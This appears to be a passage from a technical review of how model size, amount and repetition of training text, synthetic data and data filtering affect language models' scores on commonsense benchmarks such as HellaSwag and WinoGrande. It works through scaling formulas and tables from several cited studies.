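CommonsenseQA is the exception to the pattern of slowing gains. Four of the five control models climbed well above chance, some earlier than others, while the 1B model stayed close to guessing throughout:

| Model | 125B tokens | 250B tokens | 375B tokens | 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 19.6% | 21.8% | 19.8% | 20.1% |
| 5B-A0.3B | 18.7% | 22.9% | 28.5% | 35.4% |
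| 10B-A0.5B | 22.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% | 43.9% |
| 4B | 20.4% | 28.3% | 47.9% | 52.9% |
| 20B-A1B | 31.2% | 54.2% | 58.1% | 58.2% |

Between 250 and 375 billion tokens, the 4B model gained almost 20 points on one of the five tests, but only 3.5 on HellaSwag and less than one each on PIQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande. If the model had learned a large amount of everyday knowledge in that time, its scores would probably have risen sharply on more than one test.

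The answer format is a more likely explanation. Testers often present CommonsenseQA as a list of options labelled A to E and have the model reply with a letter. The model then has to compare the options and match the best one to its label. A model might have learned that a bridge is a good place to watch a waterfall from and still fail to answer "C". The model doesn't have to compare options or match them to labels when the tester compares the probabilities of the answers themselves, as in the zero-shot method described earlier.

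If Wu and colleagues used the lettered format, it would make sense that the 1B model never did better than guessing on CommonsenseQA, even though it had picked up some commonsense, scoring 48% on HellaSwag and 71% on PIQA. The CommonsenseQA prompts also included five worked examples, while those for the other four tests had none. But trouble with worked examples can't explain the low scores on its own, because the models also received five on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and scored above chance there from the first checkpoint.

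Alternatively, CommonsenseQA may require knowledge that small models acquire late. Scoring the same checkpoints again by the probability of each answer's text could test this. If the early checkpoints did well, most of the jump would be due to the format. Until this is tested, the other four tests are better guides to how commonsense grows with data.

### How much of the gain comes from size?

The larger dense model has four times as many parameters as the smaller one, and each model's last checkpoint was trained on four times as many tokens as its first. We can therefore start from the 1B model at 125 billion tokens and see what each increase adds, separately and together.

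| Benchmark | Starting score | Four times the parameters | Four times the tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.0% | +11.3 | +9.4 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | 67.9% | +4.5 | +3.2 | +8.4 |
| Social IQa | 40.0% | +2.4 | +2.3 | +4.7 |
| WinoGrande | 52.5% | +1.2 | +1.3 | +6.2 |

In this range, size and data contributed about equally. On three of the four tests, increasing both raised scores by more than the sum of the separate gains, so the share due to size depends on which increase we count first. On HellaSwag, the larger size adds 11.3 points if we count it first and 14.6 if we count it after the extra text. The larger model learns more from the same text, as Zhou and colleagues suspected in 2019 when GPT2-base did badly despite its large corpus.

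The balance may shift at higher token counts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models on 1 or 2 trillion tokens each to compare designs. The models included versions of Llama, a standard design from Meta, with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The main score is an average over 13 benchmarks. Six are commonsense tests covered earlier (HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, Social IQa, CommonsenseQA and COPA), and the rest include science questions, reading comprehension and MMLU, a set of exam questions on school and professional subjects. Perplexity is another way of expressing how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

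| Parameters | Tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 1 trillion | 57.7% | 44.5% | 13.67 |
| 1.3B | 2 trillion | 57.7% | 45.5% | 13.30 |
| 3B | 1 trillion | 62.3% | 53.2% | 11.45 |
| 8B | 1 trillion | 66.9% | 60.6% | 9.60 |

Doubling the smallest model's training data from one trillion to two trillion tokens left its average score unchanged, although the model got better at predicting text and gained a point on MMLU. Doubling the parameters, which takes the same amount of training compute, raised the average by between three and four points.

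The 1 and 2 trillion token runs also differed in how much text the model processed per step and in their learning rates (the size of each adjustment), so Allen-Zhu treats comparisons between the two budgets as illustrative. Losses on some of the 13 tests could also offset gains on others in the average. However, a second design, which adds short connections between neighbouring tokens, gave a similar result, with 58.9% after 1 trillion tokens and 58.7% after 2 trillion.

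The difference in tokens is even larger between Allen-Zhu's 8B Llama and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same shape. Meta trained its model on about 15 times as much text, or nearly four more doublings. On ten of the benchmarks, including five of the commonsense tests, Meta's model averaged about 63.2%, only 0.6 points more than Allen-Zhu's.

The additional 14 trillion tokens may have helped more than this comparison suggests, because Allen-Zhu's better text may have made up for most of what the shorter run lacked. Nvidia had filtered that corpus for quality and partly rewritten it with language models. When Nvidia trained 8B models on 1 trillion tokens from different corpora, their averages on the same ten tests differed by up to seven points.

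In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, an openly documented model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens of the same kind of text that its developers had used. The original was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They found the retrained model's benchmark performance "reasonably competitive". Using the same kind of text avoids the problem of comparing models trained on different corpora. However, they were studying how unusual training data affects models, and had deliberately added the answers to some benchmark questions to the text. Scores were 19 points too high on questions whose answers appeared 144 times. If any of those questions counted towards the comparison, it overstates how well the retrained model performed.

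These results suggest that models with 1 to 8 billion parameters get most of their score on such tests from the first few hundred billion tokens or the first trillion. The averages include other abilities, so the evidence about commonsense is weaker. The results also don't show whether the models had reached their capacity or the remaining text contained little new for them to learn.

### A formula for size and data

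In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) looked for a formula that predicts benchmark accuracy from the number of parameters and tokens. The Apple researchers did 130 training runs with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. Three quarters of the text came from the web, and the rest was code and mathematics. Their 12 benchmarks included HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande.

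The first step is to rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1:

Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

For example, 57.4% on HellaSwag becomes (0.574 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.43. Krajewski and colleagues trained ten tiny models and used their average score as the chance level, instead of calculating it from the number of options. This gives a more realistic figure for a model that knows almost nothing.

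The formula then describes the negative logarithm of Q:

−log Q = A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A, B, α and β are positive numbers that the researchers fitted separately for each benchmark. The model's shortfall, −log Q, is 0 for a perfect score and grows as the score falls. The first term on the right is the part of the shortfall due to limited model size, and the second is the part due to limited data.

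Suppose that a developer keeps the model the same size and trains it on more and more text. The data term shrinks towards zero, but the parameter term stays where it is. Solving for Q gives

Q < exp(−A/N<sup>α</sup>)

however large D becomes. According to this formula, then, every model size has a ceiling that no amount of text can lift.

Each doubling of the data multiplies the data term by 2<sup>−β</sup>. If β is 0.6, for instance, each doubling removes about a third of what remains of that term, so it reduces the shortfall by less than the previous doubling did.

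Accuracy itself, Q, equals the ceiling times exp(−x), where x is the data term. A small percentage increase in data therefore raises Q in proportion to x × exp(−x), which is largest when x is 1 and Q is about 37% of its ceiling. The gains per doubling grow until Q reaches that level, then shrink. This could be why gains were already slowing on HellaSwag in Wu and colleagues' runs but not on WinoGrande, where scores had only just risen above chance.

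The following example uses illustrative values that roughly reproduce the HellaSwag scores of Wu and colleagues' two dense models. They are not Krajewski and colleagues' coefficients. The parameter term is 0.83 for the 1B model and 0.31 for the 4B model, the data term is 0.82 at 125 billion tokens, and β is 0.6.

| Tokens | Data term | 1B, formula | 1B, measured | 4B, formula | 4B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
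| 125 billion | 0.82 | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.2% | 50.2% |
| 250 billion | 0.54 | 44.0% | 44.4% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| 500 billion | 0.36 | 47.9% | 48.3% | 63.5% | 62.9% |
| 1 trillion | 0.24 | 50.8% | – | 68.5% | – |
| 2 trillion | 0.16 | 53.0% | – | 72.1% | – |
| 4 trillion | 0.10 | 54.5% | – | 74.6% | – |
| unlimited | 0 | 57.7% | – | 80.0% | – |

For example, to get the 4B model's score at 500 billion tokens, we add 0.31 and 0.36, which gives 0.67. The exponential of −0.67 is about 0.51, and undoing the rescaling gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.51, or just over 63%. With these numbers, even unlimited training text would bring the 1B model's score to less than a point above the 4B model's score at 250 billion tokens.

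However, the ceilings in the last row depend heavily on the choice of β. With β at 0.4 and the other values readjusted, the formula fits the measured scores about equally well, but the ceiling for the 4B model rises from 80% to about 97%. A fourfold range of token counts is too narrow to show where a curve will level off. The formula implies that there is a ceiling, but much longer runs are needed to estimate its height.

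### How well does the formula hold up?

Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula without the runs that used the most compute or the most tokens per parameter (160), then tested it on those runs. Its average error was 1.8 percentage points on the held-out runs and 0.9 on the runs used for fitting.

They also tried a simpler version with a single term for training compute, for models with 20 tokens per parameter. Its predictions for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute were off by 3.0 points on HellaSwag, 1.5 on PIQA and 1.2 on WinoGrande. These predictions are good for many purposes, but a three-point error on HellaSwag is as large as the 5B-A0.3B model's gain from its last doubling of data, so the formula can't reliably predict the gain from one more doubling.

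A more flexible curve with a bend in it did better than the simple formula on HellaSwag and PIQA but worse on WinoGrande. Several formulas can therefore describe the same scores about equally well, and Krajewski and colleagues don't explain why theirs should be the right one. They call their claims "empirical and conditional". The simple formula also fit the scores of models they trained on a different web corpus, though with new coefficients, so its general shape does not seem to depend on one mix of text.

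Because the formula adds the two terms, the difference in −log Q between a small and a large model should be the same at every token count. For Wu and colleagues' HellaSwag scores, the difference between the 1B and 4B models was 0.59 at 125 billion tokens, then stayed close to constant at later checkpoints (0.50, 0.51 and 0.49).

The formula also assumes that a large enough model with enough data would reach 100%. This can't be quite right for benchmarks with wrong or ambiguous answers, and Krajewski and colleagues give a variant with a lower maximum. A more serious limitation for our question is that none of their runs went beyond 350 billion tokens, so anything the formula predicts about trillions of tokens is an extrapolation. In the example, it predicts that the 1B model gains about two points on HellaSwag between 1 and 2 trillion tokens, while Allen-Zhu's 1.3B models showed no gain in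 their average score over that range.

### Trading size for data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) tested this choice by comparing two DeepMind models. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the two models used similar amounts of compute, with Chinchilla using about 17% more.

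Wu and colleagues' dense models allow the same kind of comparison with about 200 times less compute. Training the 1B model on 500 billion tokens takes as much compute as training the 4B model on 125 billion.

| Benchmark | 1B, 500 billion tokens | 4B, 125 billion tokens | Chinchilla: 70B, 1.4 trillion tokens | Gopher: 280B, 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 48.3% | **50.2%** | **80.8%** | 79.2% |
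| PIQA | 71.1% | **72.4%** | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Social IQa | 42.3% | 42.4% | 51.3% | 50.6% |
| WinoGrande | 53.8% | 53.7% | **74.9%** | 70.1% |

Chinchilla matched or beat Gopher on all of these tests despite being smaller. Its leads on WinoGrande and HellaSwag are unlikely to be due to chance. The HellaSwag lead is smaller, but that test has many more questions. There was no clear difference between the models on PIQA and Social IQa. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU, so the extra text helped more with exam knowledge than with most of the commonsense tests.

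Hoffmann and colleagues also made a few smaller changes, including to the mix of text sources, the method of splitting text into tokens and the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and these may explain some of the difference. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that size alone did not produce the commonsense scores of the largest models of the time.

In the smaller pair, the larger model was trained on less text but did slightly better, which seems to contradict the result for Chinchilla. The number of tokens per parameter may explain the difference. Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter and Chinchilla on 20. In Wu and colleagues' pair, the 4B model was trained on about 31 and the 1B model on 500. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that around 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of compute, and in both pairs the model closer to that figure did at least as well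 as the other.

Krajewski and colleagues' formula leads to the same pattern. Making a model four times smaller and training it on four times as much text increases the parameter term and reduces the data term. This improves the model if the data term was the larger of the two, as it probably was for Gopher, but makes it worse if the model is already small for the amount of text.

Many developers now deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on nearly 2,000. A small model costs less to run for every user, so extra training can be worthwhile even though a larger model would have scored higher on the same training budget. When a small modern model improves only slightly with trillions more tokens, its size may therefore be limiting its gains.

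### Which skills need parameters, and which need data?

The best balance between model size and training data may depend on what the model is learning. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) compared two skills, answering factual questions and writing code. For each of nine compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens to keep total compute the same. The models ranged from 40 million to 8 billion parameters.

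For each budget, Roberts and colleagues plotted how badly the models predicted the correct answers against the number of parameters. The curve is roughly U-shaped because models on the left are too small and models on the right were trained on too few tokens. The lowest point marks the best size. The researchers then compared the best size for each skill with the best size for predicting general text. They call a skill capacity-hungry if its best size is larger than the one for general text, and data-hungry if its best size is smaller, which leaves more of the budget for training tokens.

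Performance on factual questions depended more on model size, while performance on code depended more on the amount of training data. The researchers first saw this pattern on one group of test sets, then confirmed it on a second group they had held out.

The mix of training text could have produced this result. About 58% of the text was rich in facts and only 20% was code, so the models may have seen too little code. To check, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code over a similar range, using their smallest compute budget. Adding more text of the relevant kind made both skills favour larger models. But at equal shares, factual questions still favoured larger models than code did. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. One programming rule applies in thousands of programs, but a model has to store each person's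 date of birth separately.

They did not test commonsense, and their explanation doesn't settle whether it would benefit more from extra parameters or extra data. Commonsense consists of a great deal of knowledge, which would favour parameters. But much of that knowledge is general. That unsupported objects fall is a single regularity that covers cups, books and people, so a model might be able to store it as compactly as a rule of programming.

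Wu and colleagues' results are weak evidence that having more total parameters helps with trivia more than with commonsense. Their 10B-A0.5B model has two and a half times as many parameters as their 4B dense model but uses only an eighth as many for each token. After 500 billion tokens, it correctly answered 37.3% of the questions in TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, compared with 33.8% for the dense model. On the commonsense benchmarks HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande, it was ahead by less than a point. But the two models scored about the same on Natural Questions, which also tests factual knowledge, so the difference on TriviaQA may have another cause.

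The answer matters for planning training runs because developers usually choose a model's size by its loss on a general validation set. In Roberts and colleagues' smallest runs, the best number of parameters varied by more than 30% depending on what that validation set contained, and at the three largest budgets it still varied by more than 10%. A developer who measures progress mainly on code would end up with a smaller model and more tokens than one who measures it on facts. If commonsense behaves more like facts, choosing the size based on code would leave the model with less of it.

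## Does it matter whether the text is new, varied or well chosen?

Allen-Zhu's smallest models gained nothing on average from a second trillion tokens, perhaps because that text contained little new to them. Two corpora with the same number of tokens can differ in how much of the text is new, how many kinds of source it comes from and how carefully the developer selected it.

### How much is a repeated token worth?

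In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (first released in 2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on parts of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. In one set of runs, they kept the total number of tokens the same, but some models made one pass over a large corpus while others made many passes over a small one. Up to about four passes, validation loss was almost the same as with entirely new text, and scores on other tests did not drop either. Further passes helped less and less, and by about 40 they no longer helped.

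Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e<sup>−R/R*</sup>)

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats (passes minus one), and D′ is the number of new tokens that would have had the same effect. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses value. The fitted value was about 15, which makes each pass worth roughly 6% less than the one before. For a corpus of 10 billion tokens, the formula gives:

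| Passes | Tokens seen | Equivalent in new tokens | Average worth of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 billion | 19.7 billion | 0.97 |
| 4 | 40 billion | 37 billion | 0.91 |
| 10 | 100 billion | 78 billion | 0.75 |
| 20 | 200 billion | 118 billion | 0.57 |
| 40 | 400 billion | 149 billion | 0.36 |
| unlimited | – | 160 billion | – |

According to this formula, repetition can make a corpus worth at most about 16 times its size and never does any harm. In practice, repetition can do harm because a model may start to memorize the wording of its corpus instead of learning patterns that carry over to other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some of their runs but left this out of the formula because they expected better training settings to prevent it.

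Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the harm directly in models with 23 to 361 million parameters. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended up worse than the single pass. A second pass was still worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as new text. They then looked for the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as new ones:

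R<sub>c</sub> ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)<sup>0.24</sup>

The measured limit was four to five passes over the data for models that saw up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten for models that saw 300. So the rule of four passes is reasonable for a model trained at the ratio of tokens to parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, but too strict for a small model trained for much longer.

Larger models tolerate less repetition of the same corpus. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on 1 billion distinct tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters, but after only about four for one with 2 billion. They found that the cost of repetition depends on a single quantity:

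z = (passes − 1) × parameters / distinct tokens

The added loss is nearly proportional to z. A developer who enlarges the model without finding more text therefore has to cut the number of passes to keep the added loss the same.

The T5 model that made nearly 70 passes over its corpus should have done badly by this measure, but its scores hardly fell, possibly because T5 learned by filling in hidden stretches of text. If different words are hidden on each pass, the same text gives the model a new task. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds random hiding to ordinary next-token training and estimates that this helps as much as having 30% more distinct text.

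### Does repetition cost a model any commonsense?

We can't tell from a small difference in validation loss whether a model has failed to learn everyday knowledge. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, also report benchmark scores. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on deduplicated web text, and varied the number of distinct tokens but kept the total number of training tokens the same. Of their six question-answering tests, only WinoGrande concerns commonsense. Three test science (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ) and two test facts (TriviaQA and WebQS).

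| Tokens seen | Distinct tokens | Passes | z | WinoGrande | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 10 billion | 20 | 5.7 | 60.1% | 47.7% |
| 200 billion | 200 billion | 1 | 0 | 65.7% | 53.2% |
| 400 billion | 200 billion | 2 | 0.015 | 65.0% | 53.6% |
| 400 billion | 400 billion | 1 | 0 | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| 1 trillion | 50 billion | 20 | 1.1 | 65.2% | 55.4% |
| 1 trillion | 482 billion | about 2 | 0.007 | 68.1% | 57.1% |

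Two passes over 200 billion tokens gave almost the same average score as one pass over 400 billion (53.57% against 53.65%), but this is partly a coincidence, because differences on individual tests cancelled out. The model with more distinct text was two to three points ahead on the two ARC tests and almost two ahead on TriviaQA, but five points behind on WebQS. On WinoGrande it was one point behind, well within the margin of error. It also scored lower on WinoGrande than the model trained on 200 billion distinct tokens, so a difference of one or two points on this test means little.

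The model trained on twenty passes over 10 billion tokens scored 5.5 points lower on WinoGrande, and 5.5 points lower on average, than the one trained on 200 billion distinct tokens. Guessing scores 50% on WinoGrande, so the distinct text raised the model's lead over guessing from about 10 points to almost 16. With the model, the source of the text and the number of tokens seen all held constant, the amount of distinct text made a large difference here, although it made little difference in the small-model experiments covered earlier.

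With five times as much distinct text, 20 passes lowered the WinoGrande score by only 2.9 points. This fits Chai and Xiong's account, in which the same number of passes does less damage when the corpus is larger, although these models were much bigger than the ones they used to work out z. The 5.5-point gap therefore doesn't apply to repetition in general. A developer with hundreds of billions of distinct tokens can train on them twice with little or no visible loss in WinoGrande scores.

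### Can a model write more text for itself?

The main aim of Yang, Zhang and colleagues was to get more out of a limited corpus by having a model add to it. Their method has three steps:

1. A search program finds pairs of related documents in the corpus, such as two pages about the same film.
2. A model already trained on the corpus learns to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
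3. The model receives documents from the corpus and writes new ones, which then join the training text.

For example, one original document was a forum post about good coffeehouses in San Diego. The new documents based on it included an essay on espresso machines and beans, and a comparison of the city's coffee scene with New York's. Such synthetic documents are less factually reliable than real ones. In the smaller experiment, an automated check found factual errors in 15% of the synthetic documents, compared with 2% of the real ones.

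For that experiment, the researchers combined 75 billion synthetic tokens with 12.5 passes over the 10 billion real ones, again making 200 billion in total. They also trained a model with twice as many parameters on the repeated text alone:

| Change from 20 passes over 10 billion tokens | WinoGrande | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Add synthetic text | +1.9 | +2.3 |
| Double the parameters | +2.9 | +2.7 |
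| Use 200 billion distinct tokens | +5.5 | +5.5 |

Synthetic text recovered about 42% of the average loss from repetition. The model that generated it had learned only from the same 10 billion tokens, so the corpus must have contained something useful that 20 ordinary passes did not extract. The evidence for commonsense in particular is weak, because the 1.9-point gain on WinoGrande could be due to chance. The gain in the trillion-token experiment was smaller, at 1.4 points.

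More synthetic text was not always better. Scores on most of the question-answering tests peaked at about 75 billion synthetic tokens and fell at 100 billion. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite web pages as clearer prose, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. They also found a limit to the benefit of synthetic text, since mixing rewritten and natural text gave a lower loss than using either alone.

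Microsoft made a much stronger claim for synthetic text in 2023. It trained phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, for about five passes over 30 billion tokens. Around 20 billion of those were textbook-style text that another language model had written to teach commonsense and general knowledge. Microsoft reported that phi-1.5 matched models about five times its size on commonsense tests. It beat the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, on WinoGrande but not on HellaSwag. If these scores reflect commonsense, a small amount of well-chosen text can replace a much larger amount of ordinary text.

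Other researchers suspected contamination, meaning that the training text included test questions or close copies of them. Contamination is hard to rule out for synthetic text, because the model that generates it may itself have been trained on the benchmarks and can reword a question so that a search for exact matches would miss it. Microsoft did not release the synthetic text, so outsiders couldn't examine it.

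A milder version of the objection is that the training text resembled the tests in form. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, had 92 open models generate text without a prompt. Recent models trained on synthetic data, including Microsoft's Phi models, produced more question words than others, which suggests that they had trained on many questions and answers. Models that produced more question words also tended to score higher on WinoGrande. Practice with questions like those in a test could raise a model's score without adding much everyday knowledge, though the study doesn't show that phi-1.5 had seen the test questions themselves.

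### Does varied text help?

An early experiment on variety used the original Winograd schemas. In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) trained language models on five collections of text: news sentences, general web pages, Wikipedia passages, Project Gutenberg books, and web documents they called STORIES. The models were recurrent networks, an older design than that of BERT and GPT.

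Trinh and Le then compared ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. They built one ensemble for each collection by training the same ten models on it, and a mixed ensemble from ten models trained on different collections. The mixed ensemble did best. Among the single collections, STORIES came first, followed by books, Wikipedia passages, web pages and news. This order doesn't follow the amount of text. The Wikipedia passages, which came from a reading-comprehension dataset, ranked above the web pages even though they were far smaller than the web collection, from which the models had processed about 10 billion words.

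Trinh and Le concluded that diversity in the training data is important for commonsense. However, the mixed ensemble's advantage may come from combining models rather than from any one model having more commonsense. Models trained on different text tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when their predictions are combined. A better test would compare a single model trained on a mixture of sources with models each trained on the same amount of text from a single source.

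Another problem is that the test has only 273 Winograd questions. The mixed ensemble answered 61.5% of them correctly, while one model trained only on STORIES answered 62.6%, a difference of three questions. Adding four STORIES models to the ensemble raised its score to 63.7%, a gain of six questions.

STORIES also had an advantage unrelated to variety. Trinh and Le built it by ranking web documents by how many words and phrases they shared with the test questions, then keeping the top 0.1%. The highest-ranked document was a passage about a boy beating a pony that refuses to jump a gate, and readers need some care to follow who "he" is. The documents resembled the test much more closely than ordinary web text does, although they did not include the answers. The success of STORIES is therefore better evidence that choosing text to suit a task helps with that task than that it improves commonsense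 in general.

In the later comparison, a mixture of Wikipedia, news and stories beat Wikipedia alone. This supports the case for variety, but the mixture was also larger. A study of variety at modern scale, with the amount of text held constant, would be more convincing than either experiment.

### Does filtering help commonsense?

Most web text is repetitive, garbled or promotional, so developers filter it. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) made filters easier to compare by fixing the model, the training recipe and the number of tokens, so that only the choice of text varies. Its main score averages 22 tests, including HellaSwag, and is rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

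The researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens each. Text with only basic cleaning gave a score of 27.5. The best filter, a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of words, raised this to 30.2. They had trained it to recognize text resembling answers to instructions and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Another plausible filter, which kept the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank (a measure of how many important pages link to a page), lowered the score from 27.5 to 26.1.

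A lighter filter can also remove text without apparent harm. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) removed low-quality lines from a 10-billion-token web sample and trained models with 124 million parameters on what was left. Averaged over five runs, models did slightly better on HellaSwag when either 8% or 25% of the text was removed. But they scored only 31%, and guessing gives 25%, so the test had little room to show a difference.

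The choice of filter matters more when developers select for a particular kind of text. FineWeb-Edu contains 1.3 trillion tokens of web text that a classifier labelled educational. *SmolLM2* (2025), Hugging Face's report on a family of small models, compares it with DCLM, the filtered corpus from Li and colleagues. Models trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu did better on exam and science questions, while those trained on DCLM did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. The report attributes this to DCLM's more varied and conversational text. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM scored close to the better of the two on nearly every test.

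This makes sense given what the tests cover. A page written to teach photosynthesis is useful for a science exam, but it rarely mentions what people do when a dog runs away from its bath. A filter that selects lessons may remove the chatty pages where people describe everyday life.

The effect is not always large. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports scores for models with 1 billion parameters after fine-tuning, grouped by type of test:

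| Training text | Commonsense tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb (general web text) | 51.2% | 54.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 50.8% | 55.1% |
| DCLM | 51.5% | 54.8% |

Educational filtering helped a little with science but not with commonsense. The commonsense scores are less than a point apart, though, and fine-tuning may have reduced differences that were present after pretraining.

Educational filters also differ in how much they lower HellaSwag scores. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes a newer filter that considers several aspects of educational value. Replacing FineWeb-Edu with this filter's selection raised HellaSwag scores by roughly three to five points, depending on the mixture, which was one of the two largest improvements on any test. Combining the new selection with DCLM gave the best average on general tasks. Changing the educational filter can therefore change a HellaSwag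 score by about as much as the 5B-A0.3B model gained from its last doubling of data.

### When does a filter become too strict?

Strict filtering leaves less text, so the developer has to repeat it more often. Suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens of web text and wants to train for 1 trillion tokens. If a filter keeps the best tenth, the model makes ten passes over 100 billion tokens. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, these passes are worth about 780 billion new tokens, so the filtered text has to be about 1.3 times as useful per token as the unfiltered text to make up for the repetition. If the filter keeps only the best fortieth, the model makes 40 passes over 25 billion tokens. These are worth about 370 billion new tokens, so the filtered text has to be 2.7 times as useful.

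Earlier work summarized in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that the best data filter depends on how long the developer intends to train a model. A selection that works well for a short run may be too small for a long one.

Researchers disagree about whether small experiments can identify the best filter. Li and colleagues used models with 412 million and 1.4 billion parameters to rank ten ways of preparing data. The scores correlated strongly with those of models with 6.9 billion parameters (0.89 and 0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Ardalani and colleagues trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of web text and concluded that the ranking changes with scale and that small experiments are often misleading.

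Li and colleagues compared benchmark scores at 20 tokens per parameter, with plenty of text available, while Ardalani and colleagues compared validation loss and considered cases in which either compute or data is limited. A ranking could easily hold in the first setting and change in the second, because a scarce corpus loses value as the training run gets longer. Neither study settles which filter is best for commonsense.

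### How much does the choice of text add to size and token count?

If the kind of text matters a lot, model size and token count alone should predict benchmark scores poorly. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues tested this with their 92 open models, which date from 2019 to 2024 and have between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they trained one statistical model to predict scores from parameter and token counts alone, and another that could also use details of the architecture and training text, such as the share of code. Many developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers also estimated what kinds of text each language model had trained on by classifying 5,000 to 10,000 passages it generated without a prompt.

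The table shows the average error, in percentage points, on models the researchers kept out of the fitting. The first column of errors comes from always predicting the median score.

| Benchmark | Median score | Size and tokens | All features | Reduction from added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 19% |
| WinoGrande | 10.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 9% |
| MMLU | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |
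| LAMBADA | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |

Across the benchmarks, the added features reduced the error by between 3% and 28%. The largest reduction was on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word. On the two commonsense tests, size and token count removed about two thirds of the error, and everything else together removed less than one more point. Some of that improvement came from architecture, so the text accounted for even less.

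This supports the view that scale explains most of the difference in scores between released models, but it does not show that the kind of text is unimportant. Most of these models were trained largely on similar web text, and a factor that hardly varies can't explain much variation. If half of the models had been trained only on legal contracts, the composition of the text would probably have predicted scores far better. The study is also observational, and the paper notes that causal claims would need experiments.

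Code was the most influential feature of the training text. Models trained on more code tended to score lower on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and the drop became clear above roughly 20% to 25% code. To check this, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues trained 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures. About 8% code was best for natural-language tests, and 15% to 25% was a reasonable compromise for developers who also wanted good programming scores.

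Muennighoff and colleagues, however, found that adding code could double the effective amount of data, even when they tested models only on natural language. The two findings are compatible if the effect of code depends on what it replaces. Code replaces new prose when ordinary text is plentiful, but when text is scarce it replaces a fifth or tenth pass over the same prose, which would have helped less.

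### How much text is left?

Muennighoff and colleagues studied repeated data because Villalobos and colleagues had forecast in 2022 that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. In 2024, the forecasters estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and some repetition. They expected training runs to use the full stock between 2026 and 2032.

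DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which is about a tenth of the central estimate of the stock of text and about a third of the lowest estimate. Some of those tokens may be repeated or synthetic, in which case the model used a smaller share of the stock.

The supply of text looks much smaller after strict filtering. Li and colleagues started from 240 trillion tokens of web text, the largest public collection at the time. Their filtered corpus holds about 4 trillion, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues report that roughly 80% of those are duplicates. Removing the duplicates left 769 billion tokens, and further cleaning, including the removal of long documents, left 482 billion. They had wanted a trillion distinct tokens for their largest comparison, so they used two passes over the 482 billion instead. Looser filters and other sources, such as books, would provide more text.

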